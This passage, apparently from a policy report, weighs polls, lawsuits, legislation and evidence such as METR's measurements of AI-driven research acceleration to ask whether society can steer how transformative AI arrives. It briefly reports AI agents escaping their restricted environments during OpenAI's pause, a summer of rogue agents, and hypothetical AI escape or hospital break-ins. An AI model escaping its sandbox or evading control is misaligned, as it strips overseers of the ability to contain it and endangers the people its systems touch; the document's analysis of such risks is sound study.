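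In all these surveys, most Americans say they want AI to develop more slowly or more carefully. But the surveys are a poor guide to how many would support a particular law, such as a ban on superintelligence, once opponents had explained its drawbacks.

### Knowing enough, and having a say

For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults in March whether the people or organisations leading AI development represented their interests. 5% said they did, 47% said they didn't, and 46% didn't know enough to say. A year earlier, 37% had said they didn't and 54% hadn't known enough, so more people now have a view, and it is nearly always unfavourable.

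That view may not be well informed. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that Americans' knowledge of AI doesn't match their own estimate of it. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, fewer than half of respondents knew how well AI can already deceive people. But ignorance doesn't explain the public's worries, since 79% of those who did best on the poll's quiz about AI considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who did worst. Even well-informed citizens know little about the models that companies use internally but haven't released.

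Many people also feel they have little influence over AI. In a 2025 Pew survey, 57% of American adults felt they had little or no control over whether AI played a part in their lives, and 13% felt they had a good deal (New Space Economy, 2025). In June 2026, 53% thought they had little or no say over whether their doctors used AI, and 63% wanted more say, according to Pew Research Center's *Many Americans don’t think they have a say whether AI is used* (2026). That survey sampled 3,488 adults (Fierce Healthcare, *53% of US adults feel they have no say*).

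Those questions are about AI in daily life. A patient who can't choose her hospital's software may still be able to vote for a senator who would regulate frontier developers. But people can easily confuse having no say over the AI they encounter with having no say over how AI is developed, and someone who believes they can't control AI at all has little reason to write to a senator. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who expects self-driving trucks to take his job, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

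### A low priority at elections

Politicians can safely ignore what a majority thinks about AI if that majority votes on other issues. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). It was very important to 44% of registered voters, compared with 84% for the economy. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most of the roughly 80,000 November voters in the AP Voter Poll named the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue. The Democrats won control of Congress, but they can learn little from the result about what to do about AI. About four in ten Americans trust neither party to handle it.

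Candidates care most about the voters they could win or lose, so they can have reason to oppose the majority view in opinion surveys, which count everyone equally. Suppose 64 of every 100 voters want AI to slow down, but only four of them would change their vote over it, while ten of the other 36 would change theirs to keep it going. A candidate who sided with the minority would gain a net six votes.

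### Legislatures and courts

Voters can remove legislators, so a law is the most direct way for public opinion to bind AI companies. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that it would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place, and create a cabinet-level agency for AI. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that Congress then went into recess before the midterms with no AI bill likely to advance soon. The new majority may be more willing to act, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

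Four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The groups, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, asked for an immediate order forbidding each company to develop or deploy any system more capable than its current best. The order would let people keep using today's models.

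The suit relies on California's law against unfair competition. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of violating state policy on the safe development of frontier AI, creating a public nuisance and endangering other people's computer systems. They also cite a California law that bars developers from claiming in their defense that their AI acted on its own. Much of their evidence comes from the companies. For example, two days before the suit, Anthropic warned in a securities filing that a catastrophic AI incident might do more damage than the entire insurance industry could cover.

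Private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property, which may be why the groups say the threat from AI forced them to divert resources from other work. If they meet that requirement, the judge will have to decide what counts as "more capable", on which OpenAI and Anthropic disagree. An order would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. For now the suit changes nothing for the companies or their customers, as Tom's Guide points out in *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*.

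A judge who ruled for the plaintiffs would be applying laws that legislators had already passed. The ruling would hold companies to an earlier public decision, which is valuable, but it wouldn't let the public make a new one.

### Data centres, employees and buyers

Opposition to AI is most concrete where companies want to build data centres. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, mostly the same people. The share opposed to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%. Local politicians have reason to notice this opposition, since 61% of voters in Pew's election survey disliked leaders who supported data centres nearby and only 8% liked them.

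If a council refuses a data centre, the developer may build it elsewhere. With ten suitable towns, each with an independent 90% chance of refusing, there is still a 65% chance that at least one accepts. People who oppose data centres may also have little interest in superintelligence. When Quinnipiac offered opponents three reasons to choose from, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. A company could win many of them over by offering to pay everyone's electricity bills, without changing anything about its AI.

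Employees have more direct influence, because companies struggle to replace their best researchers. In March 2026 more than 30 people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor, in its lawsuit against the Defense Department, according to *Unprecedented AI Industry Alliance Backs Anthropic in Legal Fight Against the Pentagon* (2026). This suggests that employees will organise across rival companies. But they represent only themselves, and their views may be far from the public's. The Future of Life Institute's poll found more support for unrestricted development among AI workers than in any other group it singled out.

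Consumers, meanwhile, are encouraging AI companies by using their products more. A Pew survey found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, and that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. People can consistently use chatbots and want slower development, because a customer can choose between ChatGPT and Gemini but can't buy a slower pace, and cancelling one subscription wouldn't slow development.

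### Whether companies should set the pace

The companies chose to pause training in August and September without an order from any legislature or court. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving such choices to them. He believes Amodei is sincere but thinks Amodei's worries come second to Anthropic's business, since they didn't persuade him to delay its share sale. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise any that got in its way.

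Amodei compared evaluators inside AI companies to supervisors inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and enforces the requirement with heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator with the same skills, working in the same office for a fifth of the pay, would eventually apply for one. If the industry's investors matched that pay, the evaluators would depend on the people they were supposed to check. This reminds Karpf of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

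Amodei has asked for laws that would let governments block dangerous models, so Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. But Congress hasn't passed such a law, and a company that abandons its promise to slow down risks little more than embarrassment.

The companies' defenders may reply that nobody else can act quickly enough. A developer can stop a training run in an afternoon, while legislators may take years to pass a law. The developer's staff also understand the model better than any official does. These are good reasons to let companies stop dangerous work without permission, or even to require them to stop, but much weaker reasons to let them decide when to start again.

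In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The company replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and that rules should apply to the whole industry, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI then decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough and resumed training on 1 October. Florida's request was still pending in mid-November.

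Public authorities can sometimes act quickly. California's motor vehicle department took only six days to bar Waymo from freeways, because it already had the power to do so. A regulator with similar power over frontier AI developers could let them stop whenever they liked but still decide when they could resume.

### People outside the United States and China

About four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China, and they also have views about AI. GZERO Media (2026) reports that just over a third of more than 18,000 people surveyed in 15 countries ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, which put it ahead of immigration and energy security. In a spring 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, 52% said AI products made them nervous, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

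People can form a view on how transformative AI should arrive and, in many countries, vote on it. But Nigerians can vote out only their own president, who has no authority over OpenAI. If a bank in Chicago replaces its call centre in India with AI, the workers who lose their jobs can't vote in Illinois. And a superintelligence that escaped human control would endanger Nigerians and Indians as much as Americans.

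Some governments have bargaining power over AI that most countries lack. The European Union can set conditions for selling AI to its 450 million people, and the Netherlands and Taiwan are home to companies that every maker of advanced chips depends on. Britain can put AI on the G20's agenda.

A slowdown agreed between the US and Chinese governments wouldn't solve this problem. It might make everyone safer, but it would also delay medicines that people in poorer countries may need most, and nobody would have consulted them about the delay either.

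Governments constantly make decisions that affect foreigners, such as setting interest rates or burning coal, and requiring every country's consent would let any one of them block an urgent agreement. These are good reasons not to give every country a veto, but they leave room for smaller steps, such as giving other countries a seat on the bodies that set safety standards and telling them promptly about accidents. The planned hotline between Washington and Beijing could also include other governments, since a rogue AI agent can break into a hospital in Jakarta as easily as one in Chicago.

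## Evidence that would tell the scenarios apart

Much of the recent news that people cite to show that acting now can still change how AI arrives, or that it can't, would have looked the same either way. That news therefore doesn't help tell the scenarios apart.

### What makes an observation informative

An observation is evidence that arrival is steerable only if it is more likely in a steerable arrival than in an unsteerable one. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

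odds afterwards = odds before × (likelihood if steerable / likelihood if unsteerable)

Suppose someone gives even odds that society can steer how transformative AI arrives. A developer then delays its next model, and its closest rival does the same. If the rival had a 0.6 probability of matching the delay if arrival is steerable and 0.3 if it isn't, the match doubles the odds to two to one, which is a 67% probability that arrival is steerable.

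Now suppose the heads of the leading companies endorse slowing down. Endorsing is easy and makes them look responsible, so they might well do it in either scenario. With likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.6, the probability rises only from 50% to 57%. A refusal, with likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.4, would be more informative and would lower the probability to 33%.

These likelihoods are assumptions, and the resulting probability depends on them. Multiplying the two ratios for a matched delay and an endorsement gives 73%, but only if the observations are independent, which they rarely are. Anthropic paused some training about two weeks after OpenAI did in August 2026, which looks like a matched delay, although Meta was speeding up at the time. But both pauses followed a summer of rogue agents, and alarm about them could have led both companies to pause even if no lasting restraint was possible. If that raises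 the likelihood of a matched delay in the unsteerable case from 0.3 to 0.5, the probability reaches only 55%.

Transformative AI can arrive quickly and still be steerable. Measurements of speed show how much time people have, but not whether anyone could use that time to influence how it arrives.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best measurement so far comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

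Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4.

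It is harder to say how much of this comes from AI. METR guesses about 80%, and is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveat that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to the company catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

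An earlier speed-up had another cause. According to Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. That was roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, and well before AI wrote most of their code.

If METR is right, though, AI must be speeding up the researchers by far more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) AI improves as developers use more computing power and find better methods. Suppose better methods used to supply 60% of the growth, and computing power grows no faster than before. For total growth to double, methods must supply 1.6 units where they used to supply 0.6, or 2.7 times as much. Finding better methods takes both researchers and chips for experiments.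 If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, they must work about seven times as fast (2.7²). Good ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra estimates roughly ten times, with a lot of uncertainty.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, 12, in informal polls, but METR considers those polls very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample and its framing, and noted how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

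Other measures mostly point to a smaller effect on researchers. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree. At OpenAI, agents put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). People there still set the priorities, and agents rarely did high-level planning.

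METR has also tried comparing people and agents by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. METR gave each of six AI models up to $10,000. The two best improved the record by about 1% and 1.5%. Beyond a budget of $3,300, no model was better value than a person, though stronger models have appeared since.

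A speed-up that stayed near twofold would be evidence that arrival is steerable, because governments could plan around it. It would be evidence against this if the speed-up kept climbing, particularly if the researchers' own share of the work shrank at the same time. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Someone might think a doubled pace is 50% likely if arrival is steerable and 70% likely if it isn't. On those figures, a doubled pace would lower the probability of a steerable arrival from 50% to 42%.

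### The length of tasks AI can complete

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's best-known measure, proposed rating a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. METR pays skilled professionals to do a task and records how long they need. It then runs the model on over a hundred tasks, fits a curve to its success rate, and reads off the task length at which the model should succeed half the time.

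The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour score does not have an even chance at every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which scored about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of around that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

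The scores rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours, because the model could do some of METR's hardest tasks and there were few harder ones to show its upper limit. By May 2026 METR was warning that any score above 16 hours was unreliable.

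Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls METR's tasks contrived and the sample of people it timed small and biased. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and that its contractors probably need longer than an expert who already knows the project. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (METR, 2026).

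Figures from inside the companies are far lower. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts based on benchmarks imply task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if AI improved as fast on real work as on the benchmark, its performance on real work would lag by 18 months. Naam finds that progress on real work is slower and that the gap is growing. Still, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents are handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often.

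AI completing longer tasks doesn't by itself favour either scenario, because AI becomes very capable in both. Tests of judgement are more useful. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

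As long as AI is poor at deciding what to research, people in the laboratory have to decide, and they can notice trouble and object. If next year's models design evaluations that METR wants to use, one of the better reasons to expect that society can steer how transformative AI arrives will no longer hold.

### Unreleased models and the developers' leads

When METR published its assessment on 5 November, Anthropic had three recent unreleased models. It had finished training them in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The oldest had therefore been ready for three to four months, equivalent to six to eight months of progress at the old pace.

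People who looked only at released models underestimated the change. The technical report on Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7, and METR got 1.9 by adding the newer, unreleased models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the company's public risk report in August understated the pace of change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

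A long gap between training and release is ambiguous. A company might be testing the model, as supporters of pacing want, or using it internally to build the next one. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how the company used the model during those months. A growing gap would be compatible with society steering AI's arrival if inspectors could see how the company used its models, but would favour the scenario in which society can't steer it if that use were secret.

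One developer's lead over another is harder to measure. Among models that answer without first reasoning at length, the top score on Epoch AI's index passed from OpenAI to Anthropic in June 2024, to Google in September, back to Anthropic in October and to Google again in December. These scores ranged from 128.8 to 135.2, all within the confidence interval for Google's December model. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the index. Anthropic and OpenAI also published proofs of VP ≠ VNP six hours apart, which suggests that their unreleased models may be close as well.

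A tie makes it harder for a company to pause alone, because any pause would put it behind. It is much weaker evidence about whether society can slow AI. Two level competitors may each fear that any pause would let the other win, or they may accept a joint pause more readily because neither is giving up a lead. The follower's response when the leader stops would be more informative than the size of the lead. If the follower stopped too, with no scare of its own to explain it, that would be good evidence that society can steer how AI arrives.

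### Computing power and verification

Governments can limit AI by controlling chips only if the best models keep needing a lot of them. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as estimated in 2024, a secret project with 1% of the leaders' computing power would take 53 months to match their current performance. Cotra's reasoning implies that Anthropic's methods now improve two to three times as fast. If a secret project could improve its own methods at that speed, the requirement would halve every 2.7 to 4 months, and the project would reach that performance in 18 to 27 months.

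That is probably too pessimistic, because the project would lack Anthropic's unpublished methods and most of its chips for experiments. OpenAI thinks computing power may limit research more as other bottlenecks ease, which would make chips a better means of control. If Imas and Garicano are right that extra inputs explain much of the recent acceleration, governments could slow AI by limiting inputs they can count. If most of it comes from AI finding better methods, inspectors would have less to count. If small laboratories repeatedly matched the frontier within months, using a hundredth of the computing power, that would be strong evidence that society can't steer how transformative AI arrives.

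METR's work at Anthropic was also a trial of verification. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held some 15 interviews and saw data on training, unreleased models and computing power. They found a substantial speed-up, which many of them had not expected, as Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The inspection clearly gave them information they didn't already have.

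It was less good at informing anyone else. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a road map. That concern is reasonable, but a rival deciding whether to trust a pacing agreement would have had to accept METR's conclusions without seeing most of that evidence.

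METR's assessment also took 11 weeks, during which Anthropic finished training at least one more model. At the current doubling time, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by about 60% in 11 weeks. Permanent inspectors could be quicker, and Anthropic has promised to host some.

Verification is the most informative of these indicators, because agreements between rivals depend on it. Society is much more likely to be able to steer how transformative AI arrives if outside inspectors can establish within weeks how fast a company is developing it, and if competitors act on the findings. So far only the first condition has been met, and only at one company, by one evaluator. The United States and China haven't tried such inspections with each other.

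Another test is how Anthropic responds to meeting its threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. The threshold is met when AI plausibly makes overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The company told investors in November that it might meet the threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stands, along with stronger safety and security practices. It would be evidence of steering if passing the threshold changes what the company builds or when, and evidence against steering if the company only redefines the threshold.

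### What forecasters expect

The largest surveys are several years old. In 2022, 738 AI researchers answered a survey by AI Impacts. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people at every profession within two years of matching them, and a 60% chance within 30 years. Most of these researchers evidently expected to have decades to respond. The 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the corresponding date was 2060.

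Forecasts from late 2026 give much shorter timelines, but they come from individuals and companies. Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, and calls this a naive extrapolation. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, who extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that AI will lead the company's research by mid-2027. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These people read the same few reports and often one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters.

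Earlier forecasts have been both too high and too low. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's estimate. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* suggested that agents might match human researchers on challenging months-long projects in under a decade. At the current doubling time, a score of one working week would rise to a month in about seven months, at least for tasks that a computer can grade.

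Simple extrapolation also underestimated progress. GPT-5 scored two hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, the best model would have reached about 11 hours by November 2026, but it reached about 40 hours, though on a revised set of tasks.

*AI 2027* predicted that AI would by now do real research tasks more than 100 times longer than those it can do, according to Naam, although the speed-up it predicted came five months early. In March 2025, Anthropic forecast that AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research quoted this forecast in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* and was sceptical of it. The forecast looks about right for mathematics, where AI has since settled some of the most famous problems, but premature for much else, since AI still falls short of Epoch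 AI's employees at their ordinary work.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI on tasks where a computer can check the answer and overestimate it on tasks where a person has to judge the answer. A forecast that transformative AI will arrive soon is weak evidence about whether society can steer it. Lifland and Kokotajlo, for example, expect a fast transition but want governments to slow it, which they wouldn't ask for if they thought it was impossible.

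### One history, seen once

Nobody can observe what 2026 would have been like without OpenAI's pauses or American chip controls, so the likelihoods in the test at the start of this section are judgements. A doctor can count how often a test is positive in healthy patients, but nobody can count how often rivals matched a delay in past AI transitions, because there haven't been any. The nearest substitutes are technologies that people held back in the past, but these differ from AI in the ways that matter most.

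METR has the same problem on a smaller scale. To say that AI caused 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, it has to guess how fast the company would have moved without AI. Researchers can sometimes use a comparison group. If Chinese developers that lose access to overseas chips fall behind those that keep it, the difference is a rough estimate of the chip controls' effect. But developers copy and react to one another, so those that keep access don't show what would have happened without the controls.

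Forecasts make the scenarios harder to tell apart because people act on them. If a warning that AI will escape control in 2028 persuades governments to stop training, the escape won't happen and the forecaster will seem to have been wrong. A forecast that nobody can stop AI may discourage the people who would have tried, and then appear correct. Forecasters can protect themselves a little by attaching conditions. If a prediction applies only as long as no government limits training, it doesn't have to be counted as wrong once a government does.

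A successful pause would similarly tell the public little about whether the danger was real. Suppose that, if the danger is real, a pause lowers the chance of a disaster in the following year from 10% to 2%. A calm year would then be 98% likely if the danger was real and certain if it was not. Someone who began at even odds would end the calm year believing there was a 49.5% chance that the danger was real. People who lost out because of the pause could plausibly complain that it was unnecessary.

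Near misses are better evidence about whether the danger is real than years without incidents. While OpenAI's training was on hold in September, its agents found several ways out of their restricted environments, which was much more likely to happen if the danger was real. If the company had waited the 11 days without testing anything, the pause would have looked pointless.

The table gives the latest readings, with a rough judgement of which scenario each one supports. A reading marked "does not discriminate" is about equally likely in either scenario.

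| Indicator | Latest reading in 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| A rival matches a delay | Anthropic followed OpenAI after a shared scare; Meta sped up | Slightly towards steerable at most |
| Company leaders endorse slowing | Four did in September | Does not discriminate |
| AI's speed-up of AI research | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 | Towards unsteerable |
| Length of tasks a computer can mark | About a working week, doubling every 3.6 months | Does not discriminate |
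| Judgement in research | METR found no AI-designed evaluation useful | Towards steerable, for now |
| Gap between internal and released models | Three unreleased Anthropic models in early November, the oldest finished in July | Does not discriminate unless outsiders know how the company used them |
| Lead of the first developer | Roughly none among released models | Does not discriminate |
| Computing power needed to match the frontier | Halving every eight months in 2024, perhaps faster now | Slightly towards unsteerable |
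| Verification inside a company | METR measured Anthropic's pace in 11 weeks; most key evidence stayed secret | Slightly towards steerable |
| Verification between rival states | No inspections | Towards unsteerable |
| Forecasts of a fast transition | Automated AI research between mid-2027 and March 2028 | Does not discriminate |
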